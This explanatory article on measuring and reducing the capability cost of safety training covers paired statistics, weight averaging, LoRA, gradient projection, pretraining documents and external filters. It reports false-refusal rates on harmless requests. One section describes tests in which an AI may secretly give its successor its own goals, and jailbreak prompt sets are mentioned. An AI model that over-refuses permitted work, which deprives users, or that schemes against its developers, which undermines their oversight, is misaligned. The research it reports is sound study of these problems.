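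| Subject | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 25.3 / 3.9 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 15.2 / 3.0 |
| General knowledge | 20.6 / 10.8 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 15.3 / 7.7 |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 7.3 / 19.3 | 4.2 / 19.0 | 4.5 / 15.9 |
| All subjects | 10.8 / 11.4 | 8.2 / 11.0 | 6.7 / 8.2 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, gains and losses almost cancel out, so its average accuracy rose by only about half a point. Yet by this measure, the model could no longer answer 10.8% of all the questions, which is about a fifth of the 54.5% it could really answer before.

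The subject names describe the tests only loosely. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sports and one about movie recommendations, and "general knowledge" includes an object-counting task. So a high rate of forgetting in these rows doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost facts about the world.

The correction for guessing can be too small. In the earlier example, a model scored 60% on four-option questions before and after training, and 10% of the questions went from right to wrong. After the correction, 4.7% still counted as forgotten, but the model might have forgotten nothing. If it picks an option at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, it got 13.3% of the questions right by luck before training. If its knowledge hasn't changed, it guesses again on those questions after training and gets three quarters of them wrong, which accounts for the full 10%. Real models don't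 guess evenly, though, and may repeat the same guess, which would make chance changes rarer.

Running each model more than once avoids some of these assumptions. Harmon and colleagues counted a question as forgotten only if the model got it right in two runs before training and wrong in two runs after it. The results closely followed the corrected figures, so luck probably doesn't explain the overall pattern. The trends also held when a second language model extracted the answers, although the worst outlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, looked less extreme.

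Evaluators can also measure noise by comparing a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a null test, in which any difference between the two sets of outputs must be noise. If two runs of the base model in the invented example differed on 80 questions, with 40 going from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, then noise could account for about a third of the 120 questions that went from right to wrong.

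### The uncertainty of a paired difference

Another set of 1,000 questions would have produced a somewhat different gap. Since both models answered the same questions, the best way to estimate this uncertainty is to work with the difference on each question. Let $d_i$ be 1 if only the base model is right, −1 if only the chat model is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. With $n_{10}$ questions of the first kind and $n_{01}$ of the second, the average difference and its standard error are

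$$\bar d=\frac{n_{10}-n_{01}}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{n_{10}+n_{01}}{n}-\bar d^{\,2}\right)}$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the average. In the invented example, $n_{10}$ is 120 and $n_{01}$ is 50:

$$\bar d=0.070,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.170-0.0049}{1000}}\approx 0.0128$$

The gap under tolerant scoring is therefore 7.0 points, with an interval of 4.5 to 9.5. The same calculation with 96 and 50 questions gives an interval of 2.2 to 7.0 points for the unexplained part. The loss is unlikely to be zero, but the test is too imprecise to show whether it is small or fairly large.

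If the evaluator treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the interval for the 7.0-point gap would be wider, from 3.4 to 10.6. The evaluator would then need about twice as many questions to get an interval as narrow as the paired one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that pairing helps when the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. A base model and its chat version usually do, because they share most of their knowledge.

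The method also works for translation, where an answer is not simply right or wrong. The evaluator subtracts one model's COMET score from the other's for each sentence, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of sentences to get the standard error of the mean difference. The scorer should receive only the translation from each model's output, so that format doesn't affect the result.

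In reading tests such as SQuADv2 and DROP, several questions share a passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong, so 1,000 such questions carry less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. If the invented questions came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.2 between the differences within a group, the standard error would grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+4\times0.2}\approx1.34$, and the interval would run from 3.6 to 10.4.

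*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles this by resampling whole groups at random many times, recalculating the result each time and using the spread as the uncertainty. Repeated answers to the same question also form a group, and counting them as separate questions makes the uncertainty look too small. Such mistakes seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

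*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores to reduce noise from random word choice. It advises against changing the temperature for this purpose. It also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. If two models disagree on 17% of questions, as in the invented example, an evaluator needs about 3,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point loss. Many benchmarks are smaller, so a result of "no significant loss" may only mean that the test was too small.

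An evaluator who compares two equally good models on 20 benchmarks should expect about one difference to look significant at the 95% level by chance.

### Trying to restore the score

In the last step, the evaluator checks for ability that the earlier tests missed by adding solved examples to the prompt or briefly retraining the chat model on similar questions. A model can still have a skill that the usual prompt no longer triggers. The retraining questions must not reveal answers to the test questions.

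The evaluator should retest all 1,000 questions and include a second run with the old prompt for comparison. Retesting only the 96 questions that the chat model newly got wrong would be misleading, because some of those mistakes were bad luck and would disappear in a second run even with the old prompt.

Retraining also needs a control, because the model may learn the task anew from it. The simplest is to retrain the base model the same way. Suppose that afterwards the base model in the invented example gets 820 questions right and the chat model 810. The gap has shrunk from 7.0 points to 1.0, and the base model's small gain suggests that the retraining taught little that was new, so the chat model had probably kept most of the ability. If both models had risen to 950, we could infer little about what the chat model knew before retraining.

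*CapTrack* illustrates the difficulty of telling lost ability from changed format. After SFT on legal data, the Llama models were 13.5% worse at following instructions. Preference training then reduced this loss to 1.7%, but it used 126,000 examples, so the models may have relearned part of the skill.

If neither examples nor retraining helps, lost ability becomes more likely but not certain, because a better prompt or different training data might have worked. Harmon and colleagues likewise note that their measure can count a question as forgotten when the model still has the knowledge but no longer produces it. They add that some of the gains may be knowledge the base model already had but could not easily express.

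### Limits, especially for closed models

The procedure measures differences between two models, but it doesn't show which part of the training caused them. Identifying the cause requires versions saved between the training stages, or models retrained with one ingredient changed. Thede and colleagues found that Qwen models usually changed less than Llama and Gemma models under the same further training. They suspect differences in the original training data are responsible, but say they can't confirm this because the developers disclose too little.

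How the gap is split also depends on some judgment. For example, an output that gives a translation and adds a moral comment could count as a refusal or as a format error. Two evaluators could reasonably report different splits from the same outputs unless they had agreed on the rules in advance.

Closed models are harder to assess. If a company offers only the finished chat model, outsiders have no base model to compare it with and no scores from earlier stages. They can still measure how much the model loses under strict scoring, how often it refuses and how much solved examples help. These results show whether format is a problem, but not whether chat training weakened a skill. Some refusals may also come from a separate filter, and outsiders often can't tell them from the model's own.

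Comparing two releases of a closed model, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-4, can show that its behavior has changed. But the newer release may also differ in pretraining, system prompt or size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Using a different company's base model for comparison has the same problem.

Only the developer can run the full procedure on such a model. To let others check the result, the developer would have to publish both models' outputs for each question, or at least how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Averages, such as the exam scores OpenAI published for GPT-4 before and after RLHF, don't contain that information.

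## Ways to add safety with less loss of ability

When retesting shows that a chat model has lost some ability, its developers can change the training and try again. They can keep training the model on ordinary text, blend its new weights with its old ones, write different safety examples, or limit how the weights change. They can also handle some of the safety through the pretraining data or a filter outside the model.

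### Mixing in pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues repaired most of InstructGPT's losses by continuing to train the model on ordinary text during reinforcement learning. The training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi^{\text{RL}}(x)\right]$$

The first part is the usual RLHF objective, with $\beta=0.02$. The last term is the average log probability that the model gives to text from GPT-3's pretraining data, multiplied by $\gamma=27.8$. If the probability the model gives to the next word of a French article falls from 0.5 to 0.25, its logarithm falls from −0.69 to −1.39. The last term therefore reduces the benefit of a change that increases reward but makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

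The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with solved examples in the prompt.

| Task | GPT-3 | Without pretraining text | With pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English translation (BLEU) | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| QuAC (F1) | 45.38 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
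| WSC (accuracy, %) | 79.8 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative, %) | 25.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

Mixing in pretraining text recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the loss on translation and DROP. But it barely helped on DROP when the prompt had no solved examples. GPT-3 scored 27.5, the model trained without pretraining text scored 13.1, and the model trained with it scored 15.2. As with the SFT model, this loss probably comes from answering in the wrong format, which training on ordinary text does little to correct.

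Truthfulness fell slightly in the table and more in other tests. When the model was instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, the share of true answers fell from 94% without pretraining text to 61% with it. This may be because internet text repeats many of the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for. The contractors' preferences between answers hardly changed.

A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. Ouyang and colleagues tested it on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, measuring divergence from GPT-3. Even at 100 times the default strength, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 did not fully recover, and the reward dropped sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to the training requests, over 96% of which were in English, so it does not directly limit changes in how the model handles a French sentence or a reading test.

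The mixture used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote in training, which doubled the training time. Preliminary runs with 32 gave somewhat better human ratings but took several times as long. The extra computation is small compared with pretraining, since the whole reinforcement learning run for the largest model used about 1.6% as much computation as GPT-3 had. A bigger obstacle for outsiders is getting the pretraining data, which many companies do not publish.

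### Averaging old and new weights

Weight averaging needs no pretraining data. A developer takes the model's weights from before and after preference training and blends them:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-a)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+a\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose one weight was 0.50 before training and 0.90 after. With $a=0.2$, the blended weight is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.58, and with $a=0.8$ it is 0.82.

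Lin and colleagues, who had seen translation scores fall as the reward rose, compared averaging with other ways to limit the loss in OpenLLaMA-3B: stopping training early, penalizing changes to the weights, penalizing changes to the outputs, and training only a small set of added weights. All of these reduced the alignment tax but also the reward, and averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them. Averaging also did much better than a KL penalty in reinforcement learning with PPO, which is consistent with the InstructGPT result.

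Lin and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which each version relies on a set of features, any of which can fail. If the two versions use different features for similar tasks, the average can draw on both sets, which seldom fail together. This would also explain why blending only the lower layers, where chatting and translating have the most in common, raised the reward as well as the benchmark scores.

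They also compared averaging with mixing in pretraining text, using up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data. Mixing did better on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation. They suggest that even this much text is a tiny sample of the pretraining data and may not cover some abilities well enough. This could also explain why InstructGPT recovered fully on SQuADv2 but only partly on translation.

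Lin and colleagues recommend $a=0.2$, which by their formula makes the blend 80% the SFT model and 20% the model after preference training. They report that this setting reduces the tax without lowering the reward, which is surprising because the blend keeps only a fifth of the change. It is worth testing several values, which takes little compute because averaging requires no further training.

A refined version divides the network's layers into three groups, each with its own ratio. It holds the average ratio fixed and uses the three ratios that best preserve the reward. Lin and colleagues applied this to two versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. The win rate is the percentage of the model's answers that GPT-4, as the judge, preferred to its own answers.

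| Model | Win rate | Reading (F1) | Common sense (accuracy, %) | French to English (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 → 9.32 | 37.47 → 38.93 | 66.34 → 66.55 | 36.55 → 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 → 11.5 | 41.15 → 42.45 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 38.09 → 38.71 |

All eight scores rose slightly. Some of the gain in BLEU and F1 may come from plainer answers, because the blend is closer to a model that had not yet been trained on raters' preferences. Splitting the network into six or nine groups worked slightly less well than splitting it into three.

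Averaging back to the SFT model cannot undo damage from SFT. Its effect on safety is the bigger uncertainty, because Lin and colleagues did not count how often the blended models complied with harmful requests. They trained on preferences for both helpful and harmless answers, but measured overall reward and, for Zephyr, helpfulness. If refusals come mainly from preference training, a blend that is 80% SFT model could lose many of them.

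### Rewriting the safety examples

Developers who control the whole fine-tuning run can include safety examples in a large general training mix, which barely reduced accuracy in *Tulu 3*. The methods below are for the harder case of adding safety training last, to a model that can already reason well.

In *Safety Tax*, training on short stock refusals nearly halved a reasoning model's accuracy. Xie and colleagues reduced the damage by having the model put each safety example into its own words before training, first the reasoning and then the refusal. They kept the original text if the new version ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the instruction instead of following it. The table shows the results for s1.1-7B, in percent. "Safe answers" is the average across three sets of harmful requests, and "harmful answers" is measured on a fourth set, BeaverTails, with a different judge.

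| Safety examples | Reasoning accuracy | Safe answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 38.3 | 55.1 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 99.5 | 1.2 |
| DirectRefusal, reworded | 48.7 | 96.3 | 1.9 |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 98.4 | 17.1 |
| STAR-1, reworded | 44.1 | 98.1 | 4.8 |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 98.4 | 40.0 |
| R1-ACT, reworded | 42.3 | 98.4 | 39.9 |

However, the reworded refusals protected less well against disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, a set of prompts written to get around a model's safety training, the share of safe answers fell from 98.8% with the original DirectRefusal examples to 91.2% with the reworded ones. For the larger s1.1-32B, it fell from 91.6% to 82.0%, while reasoning accuracy rose from 47.0% to 60.1%, still well below the model's 68.4% before any safety training.

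The R1-ACT rows also show how much a safety score depends on the test. The same model gives safe answers to 98% of the requests in three test sets but harmful answers to 40% in the fourth.

Another option is to use fewer examples, since ten were enough to make s1.1-7B refuse most harmful requests. But the choice of examples then matters even more. The original model answered all the harmless questions that only sound dangerous. It answered 81% of them after training on the full R1-ACT set, which includes harmless requests, but 44% after training on ten harmful examples from that set.

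Rewording takes little compute, because the model rewrites only about 1,000 examples, once. Xie and colleagues tested it only with supervised fine-tuning and on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

### Limiting which weights change

A developer can also try to protect reasoning by freezing the weights that matter most for it. Xie and colleagues described one such method, RPSA, but did not test it. RPSA ranks weights by Fisher information, which estimates how much a small change in a weight would alter the model's predictions on reasoning tasks. It then freezes the highest-ranked weights during safety training.

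Elastic weight consolidation preserved most of a model's general ability during training for translation, but not its ability to follow instructions about formality or gender. Freezing weights may have the same weakness, because both methods protect only the abilities that the developer used to estimate which weights matter.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes a different approach. It freezes all the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen weight matrix $W$:

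$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W$ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With rank $r=1$, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row, so training adjusts only 8,192 numbers. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, trained three DeepSeek reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on DirectRefusal, the same stock refusals that badly damaged models' abilities in other experiments. LoRA made the models about as safe as ordinary fine-tuning did, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the originals. Some scores dropped slightly, such as the 14-billion-parameter model's programming scores, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved. A rank of 1 was enough, and changing only 16 middle layers often worked as well as changing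 all of them.

They think this works because refusing is a simple behavior that needs weight changes in only one or a few directions. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights in many more directions, with an effective rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, and the unnecessary changes may interfere with reasoning. Experiments by Lin and colleagues are consistent with this. When they used LoRA on the same kind of layers for general preference training, only a rank of 512 gave a reasonable reward, which suggests that learning what people like in an answer needs a far more complex change than learning to refuse.

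The theory behind LoRA also predicts where it should fail. In a simplified model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman find that if the rank is higher than the new task needs, the damage to the old ability is roughly

$$\text{damage}\propto\frac{\text{excess rank}}{\text{dimension of the old ability}}$$

A complex ability such as reasoning can tolerate some excess, while a simpler one suffers more. In one paper's test of this on an ordinary instruction-tuned model, LoRA stopped being effective. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about such models, recommending LoRA as a safety patch that developers can add without hurting performance. It does not cover reasoning models, so only the first paper supports using LoRA on those.

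Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on reworded refusals using a memory-saving form of LoRA at rank 16. The model lost no accuracy and gave safe answers 98.7% of the time. With the original DirectRefusal examples, only 38.3% of answers were safe on average, the same as before training. All three safety scores behind that average match the untrained model's to the decimal, so either the training had almost no effect or the figures are a copying error. Either way, the comparison cannot show that rewording made the difference.

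LoRA needs less memory and computation than full fine-tuning, and Xie and colleagues did their LoRA training on a single graphics card. LoRA's effect on false refusals is less clear. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured safety only on harmful requests, so a model that also refused harmless requests that sounded alarming would have scored just as well.

### Removing conflicts between safety and reasoning

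Gradient projection lets all the weights change but corrects the direction of each training step. The software calculates one gradient for safety, $g_s$, and another for reasoning, $g_r$. If the two point in partly opposite directions, a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. Sun and colleagues remove the conflicting part in their method, SAVeR²:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\;g_s\cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\,g_r$$

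Suppose a model had only two weights, with reasoning gradient $g_r=(1,0)$ and safety gradient $g_s=(-0.6,\,0.8)$. Their dot product is −0.6, so the safety step would undo some of the reasoning step. The correction changes $g_s$ to $(0,\,0.8)$, which still improves safety but no longer affects the first weight. If the dot product is zero or positive, the formula doesn't change the safety gradient.

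*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It calculates gradients for several general tasks and removes every part of the safety gradient that lies along them, whether that part would harm the tasks or help them. It refreshes the task gradients only every so many steps, and each refresh takes one extra calculation per task.

Both methods rely on an approximation that holds for small steps, so the protection weakens as the learning rate rises. They also protect only the tasks that supply the reference gradients. If those tasks are mathematics and programming, the model can still get worse at translation.

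SAVeR² combines projection with reinforcement learning. After a short warm-up on 100 safety examples, the model trains on a mix of harmful requests and reasoning problems. Sun and colleagues call the rewards verifiable, which is accurate for mathematics and code, where a program checks the result. For harmful requests, however, the rewards depend on GPT-4o's judgment, which follows written guidelines for each request. GPT-4o gives four grades, based on whether the model assesses the risk in its reasoning, whether the whole output is free of harmful content, whether the answer matches the reasoning, and whether the answer offers something useful.

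The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, in percent. "Ability" is the average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. "False refusals" is the average refusal rate on three sets of harmless requests, most of which sound dangerous.

| Training | Safety | Ability | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 65.5 | 4.7 |
| Fine-tuning on STAR-1 | 82.8 | 61.5 | 35.0 |
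| PPO with a single safety reward | 83.5 | 62.1 | – |
| GRPO with a single safety reward | 78.7 | 61.8 | – |
| SAVeR² | 92.8 | 64.8 | 47.7 |

SAVeR² has the best safety score and the smallest loss of ability. Most of its safety lead over STAR-1 comes from a test of whether the reasoning recognizes the risk, which is close to what its training rewarded. On plain harmful requests, both models gave safe answers 99% of the time.

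The trained model also refused almost half of the harmless requests. Sun and colleagues reduced this rate to 22.3% by adding harmless requests to the training and rewarding the model for recognizing them as harmless and answering well, but average safety on two of the tests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The main accuracy figures, which show little loss of ability, appear to come from the version without this correction.

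Even with projection, the model's score on the programming test LiveCodeBench fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, although Sun and colleagues write that projection effectively eliminates the safety tax. Projection seems to have helped modestly. Without it, the model scored 90.6% instead of 93.1% on MATH-500 and 32.5% instead of 33.7% on LiveCodeBench, where the percentages imply a gap of two problems.

Reinforcement learning takes the most computing power of these options. Training the smaller models took eight high-end GPUs, while training a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 took 1,024 Huawei chips. After training, the share of the larger model's outputs whose reasoning correctly identified the risk rose from 38% to 73%, and its score on the exam benchmark MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

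### Documents about well-behaved AI

Developers can also begin shaping a model's behavior before it becomes a chat model. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model learns how to behave as an AI from descriptions of AI in its pretraining data. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. To one model's data they added invented articles, stories and textbook chapters, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts well.

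Each test question offered a choice between two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the AI's own. When the models were told that they were AI assistants, the ordinary base model chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions about scenarios that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing text about AI from the training data helped less, lowering the 45% rate to 31%.

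The difference persisted after chat training. Once all models had gone through the same SFT and preference training, Tice and colleagues tested them with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior. The ordinary model chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents.

Average accuracy on seven ability benchmarks fell from 49% to 45%. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, but the losses were uneven. Scores fell by 11 points on both ARC-Easy (school science) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks), but by only two on MMLU. The researchers trained each version once, so they could not measure how much scores vary by chance.

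A developer can add the new documents to a finished base model instead of repeating a full training run, which took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Tice and colleagues tested this by training a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from those documents. After chat training, this model chose the bad option 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for the model that had seen such documents throughout training. Its average ability score was 47%, and it lost six points on MMLU.

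The questions in this method concern an AI that deceives people or seeks power, whereas most safety training concerns people who ask for help with something harmful. Developers would therefore still need to teach the model when to refuse. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task.

### Filters outside the model

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that checks requests before they reach the main model or answers before the user sees them. It doesn't change the main model's weights, so it cannot make that model worse at translation or mathematics. Filters can also catch attacks that safety training misses. Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not cover attempts to trick a model into complying because they think defending against these typically requires defenses beyond fine-tuning, such as external detectors.

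A filter can still make the service worse for users. One filter blocked the Czech translation of a harmless sentence about an explosion, even though the model may have been able to provide it.

A system can send suspicious requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A person whose harmless request is flagged still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

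Sending requests flagged by a safety filter to a weaker model can lower average accuracy on harmless requests very little. Suppose the main model answers 90% of harmless requests correctly and the weaker one 70%. If the filter wrongly diverts 1% of harmless requests, overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 percentage points. But some users would be affected much more than others. A security researcher or a moderator of abusive posts might have half of their harmless requests diverted, which would lower the accuracy of the answers they receive by 10 points.

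Filters also add computation and some delay to every request, whereas most of the work of changing a model's training is done once, by the developer. Filters protect only services that the developer controls, because anyone who downloads an open model can run it without them. Developers of open models therefore have to rely on the safety they build into the weights, and others can weaken that safety by further fine-tuning.
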